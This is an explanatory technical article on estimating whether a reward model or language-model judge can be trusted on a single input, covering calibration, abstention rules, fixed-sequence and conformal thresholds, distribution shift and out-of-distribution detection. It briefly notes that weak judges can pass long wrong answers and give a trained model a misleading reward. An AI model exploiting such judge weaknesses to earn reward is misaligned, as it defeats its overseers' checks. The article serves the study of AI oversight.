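# Estimating where an automated evaluator is competent before trusting its verdict

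## What it means for an evaluator to be competent on one input

An automated evaluator is a computer system that scores or ranks work, such as essays, mathematical proofs, code or chatbot replies. Developers of language models depend on these systems because people cannot read everything the models produce. Most evaluators are either reward models or language-model judges. Both return a verdict (a score, a grade or a choice) on every input, including inputs they assess badly. Anyone acting on the verdict about a particular proof therefore needs to know whether that verdict can be trusted, as well as how good the evaluator is in general.

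### Reward models and judges

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. Developers take a pretrained model, add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and a response into one score, and train the result on preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two responses, and a rater's choice between them. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, uses training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, and some of its starting models had already been trained on 26 million pairs.

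The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′ with scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), the probability that a rater prefers y is

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a probability of 0.73 that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and a score of 1.7 by itself does not show whether a response is good. One can check the model's ordering of two responses against a human rater's.

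A judge is a general language model prompted to grade a response or choose between several. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), it differs from a reward model mainly in where its criteria come from. A judge gets them from the prompt, so one model can serve many tasks, but its output may shift with the wording, the order of the responses and randomness in generation. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. The distinction is becoming less clear. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes a list of criteria for the task, a judge marks each as met or not met, and a weighted average of the marks serves as a reward.

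In training, verdicts shape the model directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores from a reward model. Judges now do similar work on tasks where no program can check the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. A weak judge may also pass answers that are wrong but very long, which *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns gives the model a misleading reward in training.

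Researchers also use judges to compare models, either by asking which of two outputs is better or by grading outputs separately and averaging the grades. In oversight, the verdict determines whether one piece of work is used, rejected or sent to a person. Mathematics has become a test of this use. The AI graders in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) assess research-level proofs, some of them written as code. They agreed with human evaluation of the code 54.2% of the time, and 63.3% with a purpose-built checking pipeline.

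### Why average accuracy does not settle a single case

A judge that is right on 98% of 500 simple questions and 50% of 100 long proofs gives 540 correct verdicts out of 600, or 90%. That average doesn't describe its accuracy on either group, and on a long proof its verdict is no more reliable than a coin toss. The average also depends on the mix of inputs, and with equal numbers of simple questions and long proofs, the same judge would score 74%.

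Real judges behave like this. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 had to decide whether a short numerical answer matched a reference answer in its prompt, it agreed with exact matching rules on 99.31% of 70,431 runs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Its accuracy was about 85%, not far below the 90% or more that leading models then reached on ProofBench, a standard test, but every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither adding a correct solution to the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

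Models newer than GPT-5 still fall short of expert graders. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models and found that all of them agreed with experts less than two experts agreed with each other. "Mathematics" is also too broad a category for judging competence. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, reports that the mismatch between judges and experts depends heavily on the branch of mathematics, and that a judge's average strictness can hide it.

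There is a good statistical remedy for a biased average, and it is easy to mistake for a remedy for bad verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for screening tests. It uses a calibration set, a collection of examples with trusted human labels, to estimate the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of correct responses that it marks correct) and its specificity q₀ (the share of incorrect responses that it marks incorrect). If the judge passes a share p of the responses, the corrected estimate of the share that is truly correct is

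θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in the paper's simulations, a judge grading 1,000 responses, half of them correct, passes 450 correct responses and 150 incorrect ones. The formula corrects the raw pass rate of 0.6 to the true 0.5, but it doesn't identify which 150 of the 600 passing responses are incorrect. It uses only each response's verdict, so every pass has the same 75% chance of being right. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses were correct, the same judge would pass 90 correct responses and 270 incorrect ones, and a pass would have a 25% chance of being right. GPT-5's seven accepted proofs are an extreme case of this pattern.

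Lee and colleagues used the correction to bring the average bias in six models' win rates close to zero on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models. But the correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this assumption can fail, using q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When error rates differ that much between two models, applying the same correction to both can reverse their apparent order.

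### A definition of competence

The definition that fits the single case comes from work on image and digit classifiers. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, write f(x) for the right answer on input x, f̂(x) for the model's output, and E for an error function, any rule that puts a non-negative number on the difference between the two. The model's competence at x is

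p( E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ | x, f̂ ),

the probability that the error on this input is below a tolerance δ. The model counts as competent at x when that probability exceeds a threshold ε. The user sets both numbers. The tolerance δ fixes how close is close enough, and ε fixes how sure one has to be. A classroom exercise might call for a loose δ and a modest ε, a medical report for neither.

Grades illustrate the effect of δ. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts grade 48 Olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. If we treat one expert as the evaluator and the other's grades as correct, the error is the difference in points. With δ = 1, only an identical grade is acceptable, and the experts gave identical grades on 58% of the solutions. With δ = 2, a one-point difference is also acceptable, and the figure rises to 85%. With δ = 3, it is 94%.

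Such differences mean that f(x) itself may be in dispute, because a verdict can match one qualified rater but not another, with no further fact to establish which rater was right. Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree or that a fixed protocol has resolved their disagreement. They note that where raters differ systematically, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements instead of one answer.

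Ordinary confidence, the probability that the answer is right, is a special case of competence. If E is 0 when the verdict is right and 1 when it is wrong, and δ is between 0 and 1, then only a right verdict has an error below δ, and the formula reduces to the probability of a right verdict. This version suits a reward model best, because its scores have no fixed zero and the natural check is its choice between two responses. The general version also covers a case that confidence scores tend to miss, where the right answer is not among the outputs available to the model. Rajendran and LeVine set the error to infinity in this case, so a judge that must pick A or B when the right verdict is "neither" has a competence of zero, however large δ is.

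The verdict on any one input either is within tolerance or is not, so the probability expresses the uncertainty of someone who has x but not the right answer, f(x). Its value depends on how much of x goes into the estimate. For the invented judge above, competence is 0.90 if we know only that an item comes from the test set, and 0.50 if we also know that it is a long proof. With ε = 0.8, the same verdict passes on the first description and fails on the second. A competence estimator is a rule that produces such a probability without access to the right answer. It may use, for instance, the evaluator's record on the nearest labelled examples or, like the ALICE score of Rajendran and LeVine, the evaluator's internal activations.

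### Three sources of doubt

An evaluator can misjudge an input because the input is unfamiliar, the question is ambiguous, or the evaluator is badly fitted. Rajendran and LeVine call these distributional, data and model uncertainty, and argue that a competence estimator has to account for all three.

An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training data, as when a reward model trained on everyday chat receives a proof in topology. We cannot tell from the training data alone how well the evaluator will judge such an input. Rajendran and LeVine cautiously count the model as incompetent on anything outside its training distribution, which will sometimes mean discarding a good verdict.

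When a question is ambiguous, the problem is in the data. For example, a classifier might have to label purple as either red or blue. A judge comparing two equally good replies has the same problem, and more training would not help.

Bad fit is harder to notice because the input can be ordinary and the right answer clear. Rajendran and LeVine produced it deliberately by deleting 95% of the training images for five of the ten classes in a standard image collection, then testing on all ten. The network's confidence poorly predicted its errors on the five depleted classes. A less artificial example is a language-model judge in QEDBENCH that approved nearly three-quarters of the logically flawed proofs it was given.

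Work on reward models usually makes a coarser distinction, between epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge, which more data can reduce) and aleatoric uncertainty (randomness that no data will remove). A Bradley-Terry probability of 0.5 can reflect either one, since raters may be evenly split or the model may have no basis for a preference. *RewardUQ* examines reward models that attach an interval to each score, for example by training several output layers and measuring how far their scores spread. If two responses both score 1.0 and each score is uncertain by 0.1, the preference probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the responses are close to a tie. If each score is uncertain by 2, the probability could be anything from 0.02 to 0.98. The central estimate is 0.5 in both cases, but more labels would be likely to change it much only in the second.

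### Calibration, ranking and the measures

The numbers attached to verdicts are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 80% of the verdicts given a probability of 0.8 are right. They rank well if wrong verdicts get lower numbers than right ones. Neither property implies the other. If the invented judge attached 0.90 to all 600 of its verdicts, it would be perfectly calibrated on that test set, but the numbers would not help identify the 60 errors. A judge that attached 0.60 to every right verdict and 0.55 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly while being badly calibrated.

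Ranking is enough for sending the most doubtful tenth of a batch to a person, but comparing a single number with ε requires calibration. Calibration is always relative to a collection of inputs. The constant 0.90, for example, is calibrated for a mix of five simple questions to every proof but is far too high for proofs alone. Applying frequencies from a calibration set to new inputs requires a further assumption, usually exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new inputs would not change their joint distribution.

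Ten invented verdicts are enough to define the usual measures.

| Verdict | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right |
| 2 | 0.96 | right |
| 3 | 0.94 | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.90 | right |
| 6 | 0.74 | right |
| 7 | 0.72 | right |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.58 | right |
| 10 | 0.56 | wrong |

Suppose the system accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90. For the rest, it either abstains (withholds the verdict) or escalates (passes the input to a stronger evaluator or a person). *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which it accepts the verdict, here five of ten, or 50%. The *selective error rate* is the error rate among accepted verdicts, here one of five, or 20%, compared with 30% for all ten. The two figures are best read together, because raising the threshold to 0.93 reduces the selective error rate to zero but also reduces coverage to 30%.

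*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on a threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Seven right and three wrong verdicts make 21 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Verdict 4, a confident mistake, accounts for four of the other five.

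*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. To compute it, we group the verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The five verdicts at 0.90 or above have an average confidence of 0.94 and are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.14. The gap is 0.05 for the three verdicts in the 0.70s and 0.07 for the last two, so the weighted average is 0.10. With so few verdicts, this figure is mostly noise, and even on larger sets it depends on how we group the verdicts.

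Subtracting 0.10 from every confidence in the table, with the groups unchanged, would cut the ECE from 0.10 to 0.04. The AUROC would stay at 0.76, and verdict 4 would still have a higher confidence than four of the correct verdicts.

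## What theory can guarantee about accepted verdicts

### Weighing an error against an abstention

The oldest result about withholding a verdict is a rule that C. K. Chow derived in a 1957 paper on character recognition and developed further in 1970. Suppose a wrong verdict incurs a loss of 1, a right verdict incurs none, and abstaining incurs a loss of c, for example in a person's time. If a verdict has probability p of being right, accepting it incurs an expected loss of 1 − p. Chow's rule accepts the verdict when 1 − p is below c and abstains when it is above. When the two are equal, either choice gives the same expected loss, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes. No other rule has a lower expected loss, provided the probabilities are correct.

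The cost of abstaining, c, sets the threshold in the definition of competence, ε = 1 − c. With c = 0.2, a verdict is accepted only if its probability of being correct is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that how far the probability exceeds the threshold doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A competence estimator therefore has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

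Some errors may be worse than others. Suppose passing a flawed proof carries a loss of 10, failing a sound one a loss of 1, and asking a mathematician a loss of 0.5. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass a proof if the chance of a flaw is below 5%, fail it if the chance is above 50%, and ask the mathematician otherwise.

The difficulty is getting accurate probabilities. Take the invented judge from the previous section, which is right on 98% of 500 simple questions and 50% of 100 long proofs, with c = 0.2 again. Accepting every verdict produces 60 errors, for a loss of 60. Accepting the simple questions and escalating the proofs gives a loss of 10 + 20 = 30. But if the judge reports a confidence of 0.90 for every verdict, Chow's rule accepts them all, and the loss is 60. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow's analysis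 assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems, and later work by Fumera and colleagues found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

### What a run of correct verdicts proves

Labelled examples can replace that assumption. Suppose we fix a confidence threshold in advance, run the evaluator on a labelled calibration set, and keep only the verdicts above the threshold. If 59 verdicts remain and all are right, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the evaluator's accuracy above the threshold is at least 95%. If the true selective error rate were 5% or more, the chance of getting all 59 right would be at most 0.95^59, or about 0.048. 58 verdicts would be slightly too few, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051.

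The price rises quickly with the standard. To support 99% accuracy at the same confidence level takes 299 verdicts without an error. A single mistake raises the requirement for 95% accuracy from 59 verdicts to 93, and a second raises it to 124. In general, with k errors among n accepted verdicts, the upper bound on the error rate is the largest R for which

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ,

where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent verdicts that each have probability R of being wrong, and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading calibration set, here 0.05.

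The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the evaluator. If someone runs this test on 20 evaluators that are each wrong 5% of the time, about one will produce a clean record by luck. Picking out that evaluator and quoting the bound for it misuses the bound.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

A user makes the same mistake by trying many thresholds on one calibration set and keeping the loosest that passes, because each extra threshold is another chance for one to pass by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) avoids this for language-model judges with fixed-sequence testing, a technique from clinical trial statistics. The user chooses a tolerated selective error rate α and a risk δ. The test starts at the strictest threshold, computes the upper bound described above, and moves to the next threshold if the bound is no greater than α. It stops at the first failure,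 and the user adopts the last threshold that passed.

In an invented example, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10. A threshold passes if, at a true error rate of 10%, the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is below 0.10.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 1 | 0.034 | passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 0.058 | passes |
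| 0.85 | 150 | 10 | 0.106 | fails |
| 0.80 | 220 | 13 | 0.022 | never tested |

The chosen threshold is 0.90. At 0.85 the observed error rate is only 6.7%, but 150 verdicts are slightly too few to rule out a true error rate of 10%. The threshold of 0.80 would have passed on its own, but the procedure does not select it.

The procedure needs no correction for multiple tests because it stops at the first failure. Suppose some thresholds in the sequence have a true error rate above α. The procedure can accept one of them only if the first of them passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow. This holds even if the error rate doesn't rise smoothly as the threshold falls, although an uneven curve can stop the procedure early and reduce coverage.

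The theorem of Jung and colleagues contains two probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold λ satisfies

P(verdict agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

where this inner probability ranges over new inputs that pass the threshold. The theorem assumes that calibration examples and new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. "Right" means agreement with the majority of human annotators, so a mistake that most annotators share counts as a correct verdict. The confidence measure itself can be anything, including the agreement among simulated annotators that the paper proposes, but a poor one will leave few verdicts to accept.

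On a set of summary comparisons, Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration examples per split and δ = 0.1. The accepted verdicts reached the target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of the splits, about as the theorem requires. When GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge and the threshold was the loosest one whose observed error rate on past data met the target, the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement in 47.5% of the splits.

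With α = δ = 0.10, a threshold fails the test unless it admits at least 22 calibration examples, even if the judge is right on all of them. If the first threshold in the sequence admits only ten, the test ends at once. The minimum is higher in a cascade, where a cheap judge's low-confidence inputs go to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge on the inputs that earlier judges left undecided, and they divide δ equally among the judges to keep the total risk at δ. With three judges, each gets a third of 0.10, and the minimum rises from 22 to 33.

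### A conformal threshold

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is designed to accept more verdicts in exchange for a weaker guarantee. It builds on conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. The basic step of conformal prediction uses only the ranks of scores, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains. If 99 calibration examples and one new example are exchangeable and each gets a score, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, barring ties, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any scoring function and any distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, examples drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool are exchangeable but not independent.

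SCOPE treats the tolerated error rate as a budget. It gives every verdict an uncertainty score, which comes from asking the judge about the two responses in both orders, and accepts verdicts whose score is at most λ. On the calibration set, each accepted verdict adds −α to a running total if it is right and 1 − α if it is wrong. The method chooses the largest λ for which the total is −1 or less. With k errors among m accepted verdicts the total is k − αm, so the condition amounts to

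(k + 1) / m ≤ α.

In effect, the method adds one imaginary error to the record. All four thresholds in the table above meet this condition at α = 0.10, with ratios of 0.04, 0.06, 0.073 and 0.064. SCOPE would therefore choose the 0.80 threshold and accept 220 verdicts, compared with 100 under fixed-sequence testing. It can also accept a threshold after ten verdicts with no errors, while fixed-sequence testing needs 22.

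Part of this gain comes from averaging over the calibration set as well as the new input. The stated theorem bounds the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts, and it has no δ to limit the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. A user who calibrates once may therefore have an error rate well above α, provided other possible calibration sets would give rates below it. With one specialised judge on MT-Bench, a collection of chat comparisons, the selective error rate averaged 9.8% over 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Many of those splits must have exceeded the 10% target, though the limited size of the test sets explains part of the spread.

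A more serious problem is that the theorem, as stated, is not true in general. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of inputs and its uncertainty scores are noise. Its selective error rate is then 12% at every threshold, so with α = 0.10 no threshold is acceptable. Yet if the ten calibration verdicts with the lowest uncertainty happen to be right, which has probability 0.88^10, or 0.28, they meet the condition. SCOPE then accepts verdicts, and 12% of them are wrong. The average over calibration sets is also 12%, since sets that lead SCOPE to abstain contribute no accepted verdicts. The proof fails where it swaps the new input with the calibration examples, because the threshold was chosen using those examples alone, to keep the error rate among them low.

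Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, explains when such arguments work. If tightening the threshold can only reduce the loss, leaving out one example moves the chosen threshold in a known direction, and the usual guarantee follows. The selective error rate can rise or fall as the threshold tightens, because a tighter threshold may discard right verdicts and keep wrong ones. For such losses, the usual guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly. Angelopoulos corrects it with a stability term β, which measures how much the average loss changes when the method chooses its threshold without the test example. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also bounds the excess over the target for any bounded loss.

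For accepted verdicts the corrected statement is

selective error rate ≤ α + β / coverage.

The division by coverage follows from the definition of the loss, although Angelopoulos's published bound for selective accuracy leaves it out. It matters when a system accepts few of its inputs. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. This allows an excess of 1.2 percentage points if the system accepts half of its inputs, but 30 points if it accepts 2%, which makes the bound useless.

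In the main tests by Badshah and colleagues, SCOPE still kept the average error among accepted verdicts between 9.7% and 9.9%, against a target of 10%. When the scores rank errors reasonably well, β is small. But relying on this means assuming that the judge's scores do so, and conformal methods were appealing because they needed no assumptions about the judge. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need this assumption, and even for the judge with noisy scores, it accepts a bad threshold for at most a share δ of calibration sets.

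### An average over accepted inputs

Even a valid guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a group, so, like average accuracy, it can mask a high error rate on one type of input. If long proofs make up 4% of the accepted inputs, and the judge errs on half of them but on only 1% of the rest, the selective error rate is about 3%. The accepted verdicts then satisfy a guarantee of 95% accuracy, even though half of the verdicts on long proofs are wrong.

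Raising the threshold helps only if the judge is less confident about proofs. Calibrating on proofs separately is more dependable, and takes 59 clean verdicts on proofs alone for the same bound. But earlier evidence showed that judges' agreement with experts also varies by branch of mathematics, and each finer group needs its own labels. Calibrating for a single input would require labelled copies of that input, which would make the evaluator unnecessary. Any statement about one input therefore depends on assumptions about which other inputs resemble it.

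### Deriving a score for a single input

The ALICE score of Rajendran and LeVine makes such assumptions explicit. It estimates competence at x, where δ is again the error tolerance and not the calibration risk. The derivation begins by considering each right answer c_j that x might have:

p(E < δ | x) = Σ_j p(E < δ | c_j, x) · p(c_j | x).

Right answers outside the model's possible outputs drop out of the sum, because their error is infinite. Now let D be the event that x comes from the training distribution. Splitting the sum by whether D holds gives

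p(E < δ | x) = p(D | x) · Σ_j p(E < δ | c_j, x, D) · p(c_j | x, D) + p(not D | x) · Σ_j p(E < δ | c_j, x, not D) · p(c_j | x, not D).

The second half is the chance that x is unfamiliar, multiplied by the model's competence on x in that case. Since training data offer no basis for estimating that competence, Rajendran and LeVine set the whole second half to zero. The omitted half can't be negative, so what remains is a lower bound:

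p(E < δ | x) ≥ p(D | x) · Σ_j 1[E(c_j, f̂(x)) < δ] · p(c_j | x, D).

The bracket with the 1 in front equals 1 when the model's output would be within tolerance if c_j were the right answer, and 0 otherwise. It needs no estimation because the output and the candidate answer are both known.

The other two factors need estimates. For p(c_j | x, D), Rajendran and LeVine train a second, simpler classifier on the network's internal activations and use its class probabilities, which have to be calibrated. For p(D | x), they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of the training examples that the model assigns to each class. They measure x's distance from each class's cluster, adjusted for the cluster's shape, and compute the share of training examples that lie farther away. They use the highest share over all classes as the probability. Because this share is actually a rank, the final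 score is only approximately a lower bound.

Suppose an evaluator gives a solution 5 points out of 7, and the tolerance allows a difference of one point. The second classifier assigns probabilities of 0.20 to a true grade of 4, 0.50 to 5 and 0.15 to 6, for a total of 0.85. If p(D | x) is 0.6, the ALICE score is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. The true value of the term set to zero could be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the evaluator's competence is between 0.51 and 0.91. With ε = 0.8, the system rejects a verdict that may have been good enough.

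Rajendran and LeVine prefer this mistake to the opposite one. Whether they are right depends on how bad an error is relative to an escalation, and on how accurate the evaluator is on unfamiliar work. Suppose there are 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, and each error counts as a loss of 1 and each escalation as a loss of 0.2. Escalating all of them gives a loss of 200. Accepting all the verdicts gives a loss of 100 if the evaluator is right on 90% of the inputs, but 400 if it is right on 60%. The better policy therefore depends on the evaluator's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which the derivation had to leave out. Caution can have another drawback in oversight, because new kinds of work are often the reason for wanting an automated evaluator, and a score near zero sends all of them to people.

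### When the inputs change

The guarantees for accepted verdicts assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set. The mildest way for this to fail is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the rule that connects an input to its right answer stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook treatment, gives the standard remedy of weighting each calibration example by

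w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of its probability in the new mix to its probability in the old one.

For the invented judge, the calibration set had 500 simple questions and 100 long proofs. If the new inputs are split evenly between the two, simple questions go from 83% of the mix to 50% and get a weight of 0.6, while proofs go from 17% to 50% and get a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy is (500 × 0.6 × 0.98 + 100 × 3 × 0.5) / 600 = 0.74, the figure already given for an equal mix. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 100 proofs now carry half the total weight. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 333 instead of 600.

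Tibshirani and colleagues proved that weighted conformal prediction keeps its guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are exact. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 trials, the intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time with one. Weighting raised this to 90.8%, with more variation from trial to trial. The weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves. When the shift isn't known, a user has to estimate the weights from a large sample of unlabelled inputs.

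The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that any input that can occur in the new data could also have occurred in the calibration set. If the calibration set came from a source without long proofs, p_old is zero for every long proof, and we can't learn how well the judge does on them by reweighting simple questions. Overlap also fails when new work differs consistently from old work. If a program could tell AI-written proofs from human-written ones without error, the two groups would not overlap, and weighting a calibration set of only human proofs could not give a guarantee for the AI-written ones.

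Weighting calibration examples can fail in a subtler way when the weights ignore part of the input. For example, the weights may depend only on the judge's confidence score, because whole texts are hard to compare. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.95 the judge is right on 98% of simple questions and 60% of proofs. If 95% of the calibration examples at that confidence are simple questions and the rest are proofs, the judge is right on 96% of them. If the new inputs at that confidence are half simple questions and half proofs, it is right on 79%. The judge and the standard for a correct proof haven't changed, but the same score now covers a different mix of inputs. Weighting by confidence can't correct for this, because every example at 0.95 gets the same weight.

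Badshah and colleagues calibrated SCOPE on one benchmark and applied the unadjusted threshold to another, with a target error rate of 10%. Thresholds from RewardBench, the easiest of their three main benchmarks, led to error rates between 15% and 20% on the other two. Thresholds from those two led to error rates between 3.5% and 6.7% on RewardBench, and the system abstained more than it needed to.

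Covariate shift also assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this from feedback covariate shift, where the new distribution does depend on that data. Training a language model on an evaluator's accepted verdicts creates this dependence, because the calibration set determines the threshold, the threshold determines which responses earn a reward, and the reward changes the responses that the evaluator sees next. The standard weights do not account for this feedback.

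### Whether a system can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs could get around these problems, because the guarantee would then only need to cover the rest. Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether such a detector can be learned, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) develops the theory. It uses the framework of probably approximately correct learning, in which a problem is learnable if an algorithm, given enough training data, will with high probability come close to the lowest achievable error. The algorithm trains only on familiar inputs but must meet this standard for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the problem allows. Fang identifies a condition that any learnable case must meet and uses it to prove that detection is impossible in several settings.

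A small example shows how such an impossibility can arise. Suppose half of the new inputs are unfamiliar, and one type of proof makes up 10% of the familiar inputs. If no unfamiliar input looks like this type, the detector should accept the type, because flagging it would misclassify 5% of all inputs. If every unfamiliar input looks like this type, the detector should flag it, because accepting it would misclassify 50% of all inputs. The familiar training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on those data must behave the same way in both. It will therefore do badly in at least one, however large the training set is.

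The impossibility disappears if the problem rules out enough of these worlds. Fang observes that some conditions behind the negative theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weaken the goal. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. This weaker goal is reasonable, but it guarantees the user less, because the amount of data needed can depend on facts about the unfamiliar inputs that the user doesn't know.

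Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure an evaluator's competence. The evaluator may judge an unfamiliar proof correctly because the same logical rules apply, or misjudge a familiar type of proof that it never learned to check.

### Whether a real shift meets the assumptions

A proof can establish what follows from exchangeability, overlap or a fixed rule for right answers. Whether a particular stream of work has these properties is an empirical question, and unlabelled inputs can answer only part of it. They can show that the new work is longer or that some type of problem has become more common, but not whether the evaluator now makes a new kind of mistake on work that looks the same.

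A theorem no longer applies once its assumption fails, so it can't be used to predict which shifts in the data will do harm. Two shifts in chat comparisons each broke a theorem's assumption, with different results. Jung and colleagues divided their data so that none of the language models whose responses appeared in the calibration set appeared in the test set. The accepted verdicts still reached the target in at least 90.7% of 1,000 splits, at every target they tried. When a SCOPE threshold was moved from RewardBench to another benchmark, the error rate rose as high as twice its target.

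Trusted labels on a random sample of the new work can support the same bound of 95% accuracy for accepted verdicts in the new stream. The sample must yield 59 accepted verdicts, all of them right, regardless of what the old calibration set looked like. The bound holds as long as the stream and the evaluator stay as they were when the sample was taken.

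## Dynamic selection of classifiers on benchmark data

Dynamic selection methods treat the labelled examples nearest to a new input as the relevant ones, and check how well each available model did on them. The models are mostly small classifiers that sort rows of measurements into classes. They are far simpler than a language-model judge, but every example has a known right answer, and researchers have run many selection rules on the same data.

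Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, estimated each classifier's accuracy in a small region around the unknown input and tested the method on five real datasets. Ko, Sabourin and Britto (2008), in *From dynamic classifier selection to dynamic ensemble selection*, moved from choosing one classifier to choosing several.

### A pool, a region and a rule

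The first step is to build a pool of classifiers, usually by bagging. Researchers draw a random subset of the training data, train a classifier on it, and repeat until they have, say, 100 classifiers that make somewhat different mistakes. The classifier is often a perceptron, which separates two classes with a straight line, or with a flat surface when there are more than two measurements. A single perceptron can't fit a curved boundary, but it may be accurate along some stretch of it.

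When a new input arrives, the system finds its region of competence, usually the seven nearest examples in the calibration set (called DSEL in this literature), and checks which of these examples each classifier gets right. A rule then uses these results to score the classifiers and select one or several. If it selects several, their answers are combined by a vote. Cruz, Souza and colleagues (2018) point out in *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* that choosing several classifiers spreads the risk of picking an unsuitable one.

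Like the older k-nearest-neighbour method (k-NN), dynamic selection starts from the examples nearest to the new input. k-NN gives the input the most common class among them, while dynamic selection uses their labels only to grade the classifiers.

### The selection rules

Let x₁ to x_K be the K nearest neighbours of the new input x, y_k the right class of x_k, and c_i(x_k) the class that classifier i gives it. *Overall local accuracy*, one of the two rules from Woods and colleagues, is the share of neighbours that the classifier gets right:

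A_i(x) = (1/K) · Σ_k 1[c_i(x_k) = y_k].

The system uses the classifier with the highest score.

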